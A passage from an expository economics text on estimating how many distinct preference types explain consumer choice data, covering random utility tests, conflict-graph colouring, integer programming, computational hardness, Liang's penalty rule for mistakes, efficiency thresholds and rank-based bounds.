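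The estimated frequencies usually did not fit any mixture exactly, but the gaps were never statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.13). Kitamura and Stoye think many of the gaps come from pairs of nearly identical budgets. For such a pair, the two shares whose sum can't exceed 1 may add up to just under 1 in the population, so their estimated sum will often come out slightly above 1. In one case it was 1.006.

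This test can also lack power. UK households' budgets tended to grow over time, and a budget that grows enough no longer crosses earlier ones. With three goods, the seven years from 1993 to 1999 allow only three rational patterns, the same number as two crossing lines, so using all seven years tests only one inequality. Where budgets do cross, power depends on sample size. In simulations of one population that no mixture could fit, the test rejected 33% of the time with 100 households per budget and 98% of the time with 1,000.

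Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, uses the same statistical approach to test whether people in couples have the same distribution of preferences as single people, after allowing for how people sort into couples. The test clearly rejects this hypothesis in Dutch, Russian and Spanish household panel data.

The test needs many people who face the same prices and spend the same amount, but real shoppers spend different amounts. Kitamura and Stoye therefore estimate what households would have bought at each year's median expenditure, which requires further assumptions about how spending relates to tastes. Deb and colleagues avoid this by looking at preferences over prices instead of bundles. A shopper reveals that she prefers one set of prices to another if what she bought at the second set would have cost less at the first. In their example, a shopper buys 3 units of fresh produce and 1 pizza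 when each costs 1, and 1 unit of produce and 4 pizzas when produce costs 2 and pizza still costs 1. Neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other, because each would have cost more than she spent when she bought the other. But the second bundle cost 6 and would have cost 5 at the first prices, so she is better off with the first prices.

If these preferences over prices contain no contradictory cycles, some utility function that counts spending as a cost explains the choices. The analyst can test for a mixture of such functions without making everyone's spending equal. Household data from Canada and the UK supported the model. However, the model is plausible only if incomes and the prices of other goods stay fairly stable while the data are collected.

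Passing a random utility test gives no useful information about how few types would suffice. The test checks only whether some mixture fits the data, and that mixture may use thousands of patterns. Usually many mixtures fit equally well, and the test doesn't identify the one with the fewest types. Carathéodory's theorem limits how many patterns a mixture needs, but the limit comes from the geometry of the budgets, not from what the households bought. If any mixture fits data with 78 patches on seven budgets, then one with at most 72 patterns does too.

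Data can fail the random utility test even when two types are enough to explain them. Suppose every household that faces prices (1, 2) buys (2, 4), and every household that faces (2, 1) buys (4, 2). Grouping the households by the prices they faced gives two consistent groups, so the minimum number of types is two. But the shares on the inner segments add up to 2, so no mixture of types fits. Random utility requires the same mix of types at both sets of prices, while a consistent partition allows a type to appear at only one.

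The difference also appears when the data do fit a mixture. Suppose each of many people compares two of three items, and two thirds of those asked prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. As in the previous section, a ranking and its reverse account for every answer, so the minimum number of types is two. But a mixture needs three rankings to match the frequencies, each held by a third of people: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B.

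## Finding the smallest number of consistent groups

When pooled choices fail the test, the analyst has to divide people into as few groups as possible so that each group's choices pass. Trying every division works only for tiny samples, because ten people can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways and twenty people in about 52 trillion. Analysts therefore either look for upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of types or restate the problem in a form that optimization software can solve.

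### Drawing the conflicts

In the earlier two-good example, household 1 faces prices of (1, 2) and buys (2, 4), and household 2 faces prices of (2, 1) and buys (4, 2). We add household 3, which faces prices of (1, 1) and buys (5, 1), spending 6.

| | Household 1's bundle (2, 4) | Household 2's bundle (4, 2) | Household 3's bundle (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At household 1's prices (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | 7 |
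| At household 2's prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| At household 3's prices (1, 1) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Households 1 and 2 conflict, as before. Household 1 could also have bought household 3's bundle and had 3 left over, while household 3 had exactly enough to buy household 1's, so those two conflict as well. Household 2 could not have afforded household 3's bundle, so they don't conflict. Households 2 and 3 can therefore share a group, but household 1 needs its own, so the minimum number of types is two.

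The same reasoning can be drawn as a *conflict graph*, which has one point for each household and a line between any two whose choices cannot share a preference. Here, lines join household 1 to households 2 and 3. Colouring the points so that the two ends of every line have different colours sorts the households into groups without conflicting pairs, one for each colour. The fewest colours needed is the graph's *chromatic number*. Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, showed that when the lines stand for violations of WARP, the chromatic number equals the smallest number of groups needed to keep every group free of violations.

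Cosaert applied this to Dutch labour-supply data to recover each type's reservation wage (the lowest wage at which people would work). Because a graph can often be coloured in many ways, he combined the colouring with cluster analysis, a set of statistical methods for grouping similar people, to decide who belongs to which type.

Cherchye and colleagues used his procedure on an experiment with 148 people. In one task, each person divided a budget between holiday and shopping vouchers. In another, they divided a few minutes between watching funny cat videos and paid work (typing out names that begin with a chosen letter). The smallest partitions had 19 types for the money task and 21 for the time task.

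The choice of axiom explains much of why these counts look large for 148 people. The experiment had only nine different budgets in the money task, each faced by 16 people on average, and eleven in the time task, each faced by 13. As explained earlier, two people who divide the same budget differently violate WARP but not GARP. If 16 people all divide the same budget differently, they must be split into 16 types under WARP but can be a single type under GARP.

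Under GARP, everyone who faces the same relative prices can share a type, even if they have different amounts to spend. A person who values the goods in exact proportion to their prices is indifferent between all bundles that cost the same and prefers any bundle that costs more. The money task used seven price ratios and the time task used six wages, so GARP could require at most seven types in the money task and six in the time task. The WARP counts of 19 and 21 are right only if each person has a single best bundle on every budget. That assumption is more believable than indifference that happens to match the experimenter's prices, but the counts depend heavily on it.

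### Bounds from above and below

Crawford and Pendakur introduced the partitioning method with data on 500 Danish households. For each household they had the quantities it bought of six kinds of milk over one month, along with the price of each kind. They wanted groups that satisfy GARP, and they bounded the number of groups instead of calculating it exactly. Kopylov (2019), in *Minimal Rationalizations*, describes their procedure as ordering the data points at random and then constructing lower and upper bounds on the number of rankings. The simplest way to get an upper bound from a random order goes like this:

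1. The first household starts group 1.
2. Pool the next household's choices with those of group 1 and test them for GARP. If they pass, the household joins.
3. If they fail, try group 2, then group 3, and so on. If no group will do, the household starts a new one.
4. Continue until every household has a group, then repeat the whole procedure with a new random order and keep the smallest number of groups found.

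Every run ends with a consistent partition and so gives a valid upper bound, but the bound depends on the order. Suppose a fourth household faces prices of (1, 1) and buys (1, 6), spending 7. It conflicts with household 2 because each could have afforded the other's bundle. Household 2 could have bought (1, 6) for 8, and household 4 could have bought household 2's bundle for 6. Household 4 doesn't conflict with households 1 and 3, because neither could have afforded (1, 6).

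Two groups are still enough, with households 1 and 4 in one and households 2 and 3 in the other. If the households arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the procedure finds these groups. If they arrive in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, household 4 joins household 3 in group 1. Household 1 conflicts with household 3 and starts group 2. Household 2 conflicts with a household in each group, so it starts a third.

Of the 24 possible orders, six give three groups and the rest give two, so ten random orders would almost certainly include one that gives two. In larger samples, orders that give the smallest number of groups may be much rarer, but at least one always exists. If the analyst knew a smallest partition and listed its members group by group, the procedure would never need more groups than that partition has.

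Another way to get an upper bound is to find the largest consistent group, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining people. The first step computes the Houtman–Maks measure. This method can also give too many groups for the four households. No consistent group has more than two members, and households 3 and 4 form a consistent pair. If the analyst removes that pair first, households 1 and 2 each need their own group, which makes three groups when two are enough.

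The method does guarantee an upper limit on the number of groups it produces. If four groups suffice for all households, they also suffice for those left at any stage, so the largest consistent group always contains at least a quarter of the remaining households. Starting from 500 households, the method would therefore produce at most 20 groups. This limit is loose when the true answer is four, and it holds only if the analyst finds the largest group each time, which is itself a hard problem.

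A lower bound comes from a *clique*, a set of people in which every two conflict. No two of them can share a group, so there must be at least as many groups as people in the clique. Liang states the same idea in terms of menus. If K people chose K different items, and all K items were on each person's menu, then explaining their choices takes at least K rankings.

Random orders also help find a lower bound on the number of groups. The analyst starts with one household, goes through the others in random order, and keeps each one only if it conflicts with every household kept so far. The kept households form a clique, whose size is a valid lower bound, and repeating the search with new orders may find a larger one.

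The Houtman–Maks measure gives a second lower bound. If no consistent group contains more than a share h of the people, there must be at least 1/h groups. Liang reports that no single preference explains more than two thirds of the households in the Danish data, which by itself shows only that there are at least two types.

If the upper and lower bounds are equal, they give the exact minimum. They can differ even when both searches find the best results they can. For example, five households might form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. The largest clique has two members, so the lower bound is two. But the ring needs three groups, because if the households alternate between two groups around the ring, the fifth ends up in the same group as the first, which is its neighbour.

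For the milk data, Crawford and Pendakur concluded that four or five types fully rationalize the 500 households' purchases. Four types alone explain all but a handful of households. Liang notes that the numbers of types needed to explain only part of the sample also come from an upper-bound algorithm, and that the accompanying lower bounds show that the errors are small.

Five types is a small number for 500 households, but each household contributes only one month of purchases, and differences in budget limit how often households' choices can contradict each other. The finding is good evidence that a demand model with five preference types could fit these data perfectly, but much weaker evidence that Danish households have only five kinds of milk preferences.

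### Contradictions that no pair reveals

The conflict graph leaves out contradictions that arise only among three or more people. Suppose one person picks A over B, another picks B over C, and a third picks C over A. No two of them disagree, so the conflict graph has three points and no lines, and needs only one colour. But the three choices together form a cycle, so the minimum number of types is two. The earlier example of three households buying three goods has the same problem.

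A *hypergraph*, which is a graph whose edges can connect more than two points, can represent such cases. Liang draws an edge around any set of choices that no single ordering can explain. The choices then fit k orderings exactly when the points can be coloured with k colours so that no edge is all one colour. In the example with A, B and C, one edge surrounds all three people, and two colours are enough because only one of the three has to differ.

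The ordinary conflict graph can underestimate the minimum number of groups by an amount that depends on the data. If each person answers a single comparison between two items, the minimum is at most two, so the underestimate is at most one.

With shoppers, the gap can be very large. For example, we can apply the earlier construction, which turns any set of arrows into shopping data, to 1,000 shoppers and flip a coin for each pair to choose the direction of the arrow between them. Exactly one shopper in each pair could then have afforded what the other bought, so no two shoppers conflict and the conflict graph has no lines.

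The members of a consistent group can be ordered so that each could have afforded the bundles of everyone after them. For 21 given shoppers in a given order, this requires 210 coin flips to all land the right way. There are fewer than 10⁶³ ordered lists of 21 shoppers, and 2²¹⁰ is about 1.6 × 10⁶³, so the expected number of lists that meet this condition is less than one. Some sequences of coin flips must therefore produce none. In those cases no consistent group has more than 20 members, so the 1,000 shoppers need at least 50 types, even though every pair is consistent.

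Real price data are much less extreme. In Seror's grocery data, 99% of pairs were compatible but only about 37% shared a group, which could easily be misread as evidence of a gap.

Long cycles could cause this, but they don't have to. If 1% of pairs among the 480 households conflict, the average household conflicts with about five others. If those conflicts fell at random, separating every conflicting pair would usually take three or four groups. Two random households would share a group 33% of the time with three equal groups and 25% of the time with four, so pairwise conflicts alone could produce a figure like 37%. To find out whether longer cycles matter, an analyst can compare the minimum number of groups needed to separate all conflicting pairs with the minimum needed for every group to satisfy GARP.

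### Exact answers

If the bounds don't meet, the analyst can write the search as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Suppose there are N households. Let z(i, c) be 1 if household i is in group c and 0 otherwise, and let y(c) be 1 if anybody uses group c. If only pairwise conflicts matter, the program minimizes the sum of the y(c) subject to these rules:

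- For each household i, the z(i, c) add up to 1, so everyone is in exactly one group.
- z(i, c) ≤ y(c), so a group with members counts towards the total.
- z(i, c) + z(j, c) ≤ 1 for every group c and every pair i and j that conflict.

For GARP, the last rule gives way to one that prevents cycles of any length. Each household gets a number r(i) between 0 and N − 1, its position in its own group's ranking. Whenever household i's bundle is strictly and directly revealed preferred to household j's, the program requires

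r(i) − r(j) ≥ 1 − N·(2 − z(i, c) − z(j, c)) for every group c.

If both households are in group c, the bracket is zero and i must rank at least one place above j. If either is outside the group, the right-hand side is 1 − N or lower, which any two positions satisfy. The constraint for weak comparisons omits the 1, so the two households may rank equally. Positions that satisfy these constraints within a group exist exactly when no cycle contains a strict comparison, which is what GARP requires.

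With 500 households and five possible groups, the problem could have about 1.2 million constraints, but only if every household could have afforded every other household's bundle. Relabelling the groups also gives an equivalent solution, so a solver can waste most of its time on copies. The analyst can reduce this duplication by first finding a large clique, meaning a set of households no two of which can share a group, and putting each member in a separate group.

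Another approach begins with the pairwise version and adds rules for longer cycles only when they turn up. The analyst solves the colouring problem, then tests each group for GARP. If a group contains a cycle, the analyst adds a rule that the households in that cycle can't all be in the same group, and solves the problem again. For the people who chose among A, B and C, the first solution is a single group. That group contains a cycle, so the second solution splits the three people into two groups, both of which pass.

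The program includes only some of the constraints, so the number of groups it finds can't exceed the true minimum. Once every group passes the revealed-preference test, the partition is consistent, so that number is the true minimum.

Bounds make the exact problem smaller. If a clique shows that at least four types are necessary and a random-order search has found a partition into five, the only remaining question is whether everybody can be divided into four consistent groups. Cherchye and colleagues solved the 148-person problems with CPLEX, a commercial optimization program. They had to solve many of them because they wanted the minimum for each subgroup by age, gender, education and so on, and again for 200 random subsamples.

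### Why the problem is hard in general

No known method is fast for every data set. The same construction turns any graph into shopping data if each line is treated as two arrows, one in each direction. Whenever one shopper can afford what another bought, the reverse is then also true, so any cycle contains a pair of shoppers who conflict. The minimum number of types, whether by WARP or by GARP, is exactly the chromatic number of the original graph. A method that always found the smallest partition quickly could therefore also quickly find the fewest colours needed for any graph, and graph colouring is on the same 1972 list of NP-complete problems as the problem behind the Houtman–Maks measure.

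Apesteguia and Ballester (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, reach the same conclusion for choices from menus. Finding the preference is simple if the analyst sees a choice from every possible menu and the choices satisfy WARP. Without restrictions on the choices or on which menus the analyst sees, finding a smallest set of preferences that explains the choices is intractable.

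Demuynck (2011), in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior*, proved that deciding whether K rankings are enough is NP-complete for any K of two or more. Deciding whether one ranking is enough is easy, since it only takes a search for cycles. Two rankings are harder because of cycles that involve more than two people. If only pairwise conflicts count, deciding whether two groups suffice is easy. Any person can go in group 1, everyone they conflict with in group 2, everyone those people conflict with in group 1, and so on, starting again with a new person if some people have no link to the rest. Either everyone gets a group, or two people in the same group conflict and two groups are not enough. This method fails for a cycle of three people, because the cycle rules out putting all three together but doesn't determine which of them to separate.

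These results describe the worst case, and real data may be far from it. The Danish study had only six goods for 500 households, and with a limited number of goods, some patterns of conflict can't occur.

The problem is easy with two goods. Rose proved in 1958 that WARP is enough in this case, so longer cycles need not be checked. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, showed that the two-good conflict graph is *perfect*, meaning that the chromatic number of the graph and of each induced subgraph equals the size of its largest clique. They assume that all the bundles are different and that there are no ties, so choosing one bundle when another is affordable always reveals a strict preference.

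Boodaghians and Vetta's proof uses the positions of households' bundles on a chart of the two goods. When two households conflict, neither bundle can contain more of both goods, so one lies to the upper left of the other. They show that if a household conflicts with two others that don't conflict with each other, both of their bundles lie on the same side of its own. This applies to every household in a ring of five or more where only neighbours conflict. If one household's neighbours are both to its lower right, then each of them has that household to its upper left, and so must have its other neighbour to its upper left too. Households around the ring therefore alternate between having both neighbours to the lower right and both to the upper left, which is possible only if the ring has an even number of households.

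So with two goods, the ring of five for which the clique bound was too low can't occur, and neither can the reverse pattern, in which each household conflicts with everyone except its neighbours. Chudnovsky, Robertson, Seymour and Thomas published a proof in 2006 that a graph without odd rings or odd reversed rings is perfect.

In a two-good study, the smallest number of types therefore equals the size of the largest clique, which is the largest set of people who all conflict with one another. A computer can also find the groups, because an algorithm known since the 1980s colours any perfect graph in polynomial time. The random-order procedure is still not guaranteed to find the smallest number, even with two goods. For the four households above, a bad order gave three groups when two were enough.

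Boodaghians and Vetta show that finding the smallest number of choices to delete so that the rest satisfy GARP is quick with two goods and NP-complete with three. Forming the fewest groups is a different problem, so their result for three goods leaves open how hard it is to find the smallest partition for a fixed number of goods above two.

In the usual approach, every observed choice must be best according to at least one ranking. Kopylov avoids the difficulty by also requiring that whatever a ranking puts first on a menu be something people choose from that menu. For example, if everyone who compares A with B picks A, no ranking may place B above A. This rules out explaining everything with a ranking and its reverse.

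He illustrates the idea with a well-known example by the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce. Half of travellers take a taxi, whether the alternative is a blue bus, a red bus or both. When both buses run, more people choose the blue one than the red one. If the analyst ignores choices as rare as the red bus is in that case, two rankings explain the pattern: taxi over blue over red, and blue over red over taxi.

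For up to k rankings of N items, the running time of his method grows in proportion to N^(k+1), and the method needs choices only from menus of up to k + 1 items. With two rankings, doubling the number of items multiplies the running time by about eight. The analyst must know the share of people who choose each item from each menu, which one month of purchases from each of 500 households with different budgets doesn't provide.

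### The most rankings that could ever be needed

An upper limit on the number of rankings shows whether a count is low enough to be informative. For one person choosing from menus drawn from m items, the limit is m − 1, the result from Kalai and colleagues mentioned earlier. With one ranking for each item, placing that item on top, m rankings are enough. To use one fewer, pick an item b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For every other item, write a ranking that puts that item first and b second. A choice of any item other than b fits the ranking with that item on top. If the person chooses b, some other item must be missing from the menu, and b is the best available option in the ranking that puts the missing item first.

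Their counting argument also implies that some pattern of choices needs all m − 1 groups whenever there are more than 19 items. They found it hard to construct such a pattern, but an earlier version of their paper used projective geometry to construct one for certain values of m.

For a population, the limit rises to m, because different people can choose different items from the full menu. If every item is someone's choice from the full menu, m rankings are necessary, because each ranking has only one top item. If nobody faces the full menu, the limit is still m − 1.

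Few of these limits are informative about purchases. If 500 households all buy different bundles, there are 500 items, so the limit is no lower than the number of households. Under GARP, the number of different relative prices gives a tighter limit, as in the experiment with vouchers and cat videos. If every household in a study faced one of five sets of relative prices, five types would always be enough to satisfy GARP, so finding that five were enough would tell the analyst nothing about tastes.

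A high count can also come from a simple rule that doesn't maximize anything. Kalai and colleagues considered a person who always chooses the second-best item, such as a diner who orders the second-cheapest wine. Explaining these choices takes log₂ m rankings, rounded up, where m is the number of items. If a restaurant varied its list to offer every possible selection from 16 wines, and every customer ordered the second-cheapest, the minimum number of types would be four, even though all the customers followed the same rule.

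Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale takes even more rankings. With m candidates, the number needed is more than m − 6√m and at most m − √m + 1, so with 100 candidates this one voter needs between 41 and 91 rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposite rankings, which the voter tries to balance, may explain this behaviour better. But counting rankings means assigning each choice to a single ranking, so the count can't represent balancing.

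All these limits apply when the analyst can assign each choice to a ranking separately. When each person's choices have to stay together, the number of types can be much higher. If everyone consistently answers every possible comparison between m items, each person reveals a complete ranking, and a sample that includes every possible ranking needs one type for each. That is six types for three items and over 3.6 million for ten, so in practice the limit is the number of people in the sample.

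## Separating mistakes from real differences in preference

The counts in the previous section are exact, so every choice has to fit one of the rankings. But people sometimes misread a label or pick up the wrong carton. When such a mistake fits none of the rankings already in use, an exact count adds another ranking to explain it.

Suppose everyone in a sample likes the same item best on a menu of ten. Each person chooses it 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine by mistake, each with equal probability. People who choose different items from the same menu can't share a strict ranking, so the minimum number of types equals the number of different items chosen. That is about two on average with 20 people, about five with 100, and almost always ten with 1,000. The true number of types is one, so the count gets further from it as the sample grows.

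Mistakes can also hide a preference. Liang describes a person who has two rankings of 100 items that differ only in the order of the last two. The rankings lead to different choices only when the menu is just those two items. If that menu never comes up, or the person makes a mistake when it does, one ranking may explain all the observed choices.

### Charging for each ranking

Liang's remedy is to make each ranking earn its place. Let ε_k be the smallest number of choices that any set of k rankings leaves unexplained. The analyst sets a positive number λ and picks the k that minimizes

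k + λε_k,

taking the smaller k if there is a tie. Adding a ranking raises the first term by 1 and lowers the second by λ for each newly explained choice, so it pays only if it explains more than 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as mistakes.

If λ is above 1, explaining even one more choice justifies a new ranking, so the rule gives the exact number of rankings needed to explain every choice. If λ is below 1/ε₁, a single ranking is always best, and the analyst treats the choices it can't explain as mistakes. The share of choices that this ranking explains is the Houtman–Maks measure. Values of λ in between balance the number of rankings against the number of unexplained choices. As λ rises, the rule may skip from one ranking to three if the third explains more new choices than the second did.

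The analyst can find ε_k by adapting the integer program from the previous section. They fix the number of groups at k, allow choices to go unassigned, and maximize the number assigned to a group. In general, this is at least as hard as finding the exact count.

In one of Liang's examples, restaurant customers choose among ten main courses. They prefer dishes that are hard to cook when frog's legs are on the menu and easy dishes when they aren't, though they sometimes choose something else. She calculates that the best single ranking explains about half of the choices and two rankings explain roughly nine in ten, while explaining every choice takes six. If λ is set so that each new ranking must explain, say, another tenth of the data, the estimate is two.

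### When the rule finds the right number

Liang proves that the rule can recover the true number of preferences, K, when each choice comes from one of the K preferences, menus are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and people pick their favourite from every menu with probability at least 1 − p. The analyst doesn't see which preference produced each choice, and the result holds whatever people pick when they don't pick their favourite.

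The analyst chooses a number p̄ somewhat above the true error rate p and sets λ = 1/(p̄n), where n is the number of choices. A new ranking then has to explain more than p̄n additional choices. The probability that the rule gives exactly K approaches 1 as n grows, provided that

δ > p̄/(1 − p̄)^K.

The number δ measures how often conflicting preferences would show up in the data if nobody made mistakes. If people make K choices, picking a different item each time, and all K items are available every time, then explaining those choices takes K rankings, as with a clique. In a large sample, δ is the largest possible number of non-overlapping sets of this kind, divided by the total number of choices. Since each set uses K choices, δ can't exceed 1/K.

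If half of all choices come from one ranking and half from its reverse, on menus of at least two items, δ reaches its maximum of 1/2. In the earlier example of three rankings of three items, two of which put x₁ first, δ is zero because a set would need three different choices from the full menu, and nobody chooses x₂ from it. Pairwise comparisons have the same problem, because a menu of two items can't produce three different choices. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such data if there are three or more preferences.

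The proof first rules out using more than K rankings, then fewer. Because p̄ is above the true error rate, a large sample will almost certainly contain fewer than p̄n mistakes. K rankings explain every other choice, so a further ranking could explain fewer than p̄n additional choices, which is too few to justify adding it. A set of K conflicting choices contains no mistakes with probability at least (1 − p)^K, so the condition on δ ensures that more than p̄n sets are free of mistakes. Fewer than K rankings would leave at least one choice in each of those sets unexplained, which is too many to justify dropping a ranking.

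Since δ is at most 1/K, no data can meet the condition if mistakes are too common. The highest error rate it allows is about 27% with two preferences, 18% with three, 11% with five and under 6% with ten.

The condition also fails when a minority is too small. Two error-free choices from the same ranking never conflict, so each set must contain one choice from each ranking, and δ can't exceed the share of choices that come from the rarest one. If a group with unusual tastes makes 3% of the choices and the analyst assumes an error rate of 5%, the theorem can't apply, and the rule will usually treat the group's choices as mistakes.

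Random variation also matters in smaller samples. With 500 choices and a true error rate of 5%, there is about a 13% chance of more than 30 mistakes, the number allowed by an assumed rate of 6%. Assuming 8% reduces the chance of exceeding the allowance to well under 1%, but it also raises the number of choices that each ranking must explain.

### The milk data again

Liang applied the rule to Crawford and Pendakur's 500 Danish households. The table shows how many households remain unexplained with each number of types. Liang gives the figures for one and two types, and those for three and four follow from her thresholds.

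| Types | Households left unexplained | Extra households the last type explains | Assumed error rates that give this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 | 20% or more |
| 2 | 79 | 100 | 10.6% to 20% |
| 3 | 26 | 53 | 3.6% to 10.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | Below 1.6% |

With an assumed error rate of 5%, a new type has to explain more than 25 households, so λ is 1/25, or 0.04. For one to five types, k + λε_k is 8.16, 5.16, 4.04, 4.32 and 5, so it is smallest with three types. As the assumed error rate rises from zero, the number of types falls to four at 1.6%, where the fifth type no longer explains enough households to be included, and to one at 20%.

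An error rate of at least 1.6% eliminates the fifth type because it makes p̄n at least 8 and therefore λ at most 1/8. The 2016 version of Liang's paper prints this inequality backwards, as λ ≥ 1/8, which would favour five types. The ranges in the 2018 version confirm that four types require λ between 0.056 and 0.125.

Liang also works out what would have to be true for each number of types to be correct. Five types would require an error rate of at most 1.6% and a δ of at most 1.7%, which for 500 households means at most eight separate sets of five mutually conflicting households. Four types would require an error rate of at most 3.6% and a δ of at most about 4%. Liang suggests that if an analyst finds these requirements too strict, the last two types are better understood as mistakes.

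The rule can contradict its own assumption, however. If there are K preferences and at most m mistakes, K rankings explain all but at most m choices, so ε_K is at most m. The true number of preferences must therefore be at least the smallest k for which ε_k ≤ m. This lower bound needs no condition on δ and holds in a sample of any size. For the milk data, it is often higher than the number that Liang's rule gives:

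| Assumed error rate | Mistakes allowed | Types by Liang's rule | Lower bound on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3% | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 25 | 3 | 4 |
| 15% | 75 | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 125 | 1 | 2 |
| 40% | 200 | 1 | 1 |

At 25%, for example, Liang's rule gives one type. But one type leaves 179 households unexplained, more than the 125 mistakes the assumption allows. If the assumption is right, there must be at least two preferences, and the theorem doesn't apply because δ is too small.

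The number from Liang's rule is never higher than this lower bound, because a ranking is worth adding only if it explains more than p̄n choices that the others leave unexplained. So Liang's number is also a lower bound, but a weaker one. When the theorem's condition holds, both approaches give K in large samples. I'd therefore use the simpler bound, which stays valid when the condition fails.

Both depend on values of ε_k that may be slightly too high, which could change a bound that is close to a threshold. For example, the lower bound at a 15% error rate would fall from three to two if two types could explain four more households.

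Both also depend on an error rate that the milk data can't provide. Each household appears only once, so an unusual month of purchases could reflect a mistake or unusual preferences.

### Allowing small mistakes instead of rare ones

An analyst can keep all the choices, rather than discarding some, and shrink everyone's budget by a fixed threshold e, as in the efficiency index. The analyst then looks for the fewest groups whose pooled choices satisfy GARP on the smaller budgets.

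Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and nobody buys a bundle they like less than something they could have bought with 90% of the money. Then every comparison kept at that threshold correctly describes the buyer's preference, and the smallest number of groups is again a lower bound on the number of preferences.

Seror uses this relaxation to allow for small mistakes in choosing, measurement errors and short-run lapses. With a 10% tolerance in the grocery data, the main demographic differences kept their signs and their order of size. This supports the findings about which characteristics go with different choices, but it doesn't show that the number of groups would stay the same.

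Liang's rule suits rare mistakes of any size, while an efficiency threshold suits frequent mistakes that each cost little. If one shopper in a thousand picks up an expensive carton by accident, Liang's rule counts one unexplained choice, but the efficiency threshold might have to fall a long way to allow for that purchase. If all thousand shoppers spend slightly carelessly, a threshold of 0.98 may be enough to allow for the resulting contradictions, but Liang's rule might have to leave a large share of the shoppers unexplained.

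The four households from the previous section need two types at any threshold above 0.8 but only one at 0.8. To get one type from Liang's rule, the analyst would have to treat half of the households as mistaken. The households may have made no mistakes, in which case both allowances would merge people with different tastes.

An efficiency threshold can also make real differences impossible to detect when prices vary little. Suppose the relative price of any two goods differs between two people by at most a factor r. Their purchases can conflict at threshold e only if r is at least 1/e². At a threshold of 0.9, relative prices must differ by more than 23% before any two people can conflict, however much their tastes differ. At 0.95, they must differ by about 11%. An analyst who reports fewer types after relaxing the test should check how much prices varied.

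### Asking the same people twice

Suppose an analyst asks each person once to choose between A and B, and 90% choose A. Perhaps everybody prefers A and makes mistakes 10% of the time, or perhaps 10% of people prefer B. The analyst can't distinguish these possibilities from one answer per person, but can by asking everyone a second time, if each person's mistakes on the two occasions are unrelated.

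This table gives the share of people who would give each pair of answers in two populations. In one, everyone prefers A. In the other, half prefer A and half prefer B. In both, each answer has a 10% chance of being a mistake.

| First answer | Everyone prefers A: second answer A | Everyone prefers A: second answer B | Even split: second answer A | Even split: second answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
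| A | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

With a single preference for A, the chance that a person chooses A twice is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With an even split, it is 0.41, the average of 0.81 and 0.01, because people who prefer B choose A twice only if they make a mistake both times. In both populations, 18% of people contradict themselves, so individual consistency doesn't distinguish the two populations.

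If everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 10% of the time, the first answer doesn't help to predict the second, because 90% of people choose A the second time whatever they chose first. If preferences are evenly split between A and B and the error rate is the same, the first answer does help. Of those who first chose A, 82% choose A the second time, compared with 18% of those who first chose B.

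The *rank* of a table measures this difference. It is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the single-preference table, the first row is nine times the second, so the rank is 1. In the other table, neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2013), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of the Number of Components in Multivariate Mixtures*, proved that the rank of the table of joint probabilities for two answers is a lower bound on the number of types. If the two answers are independent among people of the same type, each type's table has rank 1, since each entry is the probability of the first answer times the probability of the second. With M types, the population's table is a weighted sum of M of these tables, so its rank is at most M. A table of rank 2 therefore needs at least two types.

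The size of the table limits the bound. Two questions with two possible answers each can reveal at most two types. With four such questions, the analyst can cross the four possible answers to one pair with the four possible answers to the other, which can reveal up to four types. Ten questions in two groups of five give a table with 32 rows and 32 columns, but filling its 1,024 cells takes a lot of people.

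The rank can also be lower than the number of types needed to produce the table. Suppose four equally common types answer two questions. On the first, each type always gives an answer that no other type gives. On the second, which has options W, X, Y and Z, one type splits its answers evenly between W and X, another between Y and Z, a third between W and Y, and the last between X and Z. The first two types' combined answers to the second question match those of the last two, so the table has rank 3, but no three types could produce it. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that such cases have probability zero if types' answers are drawn at random, and can't occur when either question has three or fewer options.

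Types can also be missed because the data don't distinguish them at all. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022) explains that these methods generally give the exact number of types only if the analyst knows an upper limit on that number or assumes that no type's behaviour is a combination of the others'.

### Estimating the rank

In a real sample, the rows are almost never exact multiples of each other, so the analyst needs a statistical test. For two questions with two answers each, testing for rank 1 amounts to testing whether the answers are independent. If 100 people answered in exactly the even-split proportions above, the chi-squared statistic would be 41, far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. If mistakes occurred 40% of the time instead of 10%, the entries would be 0.26 and 0.24, the statistic would be 0.16, and it would take about 2,400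 people to reach the cut-off. Unlike Liang's theorem, the rank bound has no maximum error rate, but frequent mistakes require much larger samples.

For larger tables, Kasahara and Shimotsu test rank 0, then rank 1, and so on, and stop at the first rank they can't reject. At each step, they use a statistic by Frank Kleibergen and Richard Paap to test whether the part of the table that rank leaves unexplained could be sampling noise. Kasahara and Shimotsu suggest using a table with one more row and one more column than the largest number of types the analyst wants to allow for, because finer tables can reveal more types but also contain more noise.

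If the answers are quantities, such as litres of milk, the analyst must first sort them into ranges, and the result may depend on the ranges chosen. *Estimation of the Number of Components of Non-Parametric Multivariate Finite Mixture Models* (2019) points out that a poor choice can give a bound below the true number of types even in a huge sample. Its method uses the whole distribution of answers instead, and in large samples its bound is at least as high as the one from ranges. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) extends the rank test beyond consumer choice to study differences in production functions, without assuming a particular distribution for the errors.

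### What each approach assumes

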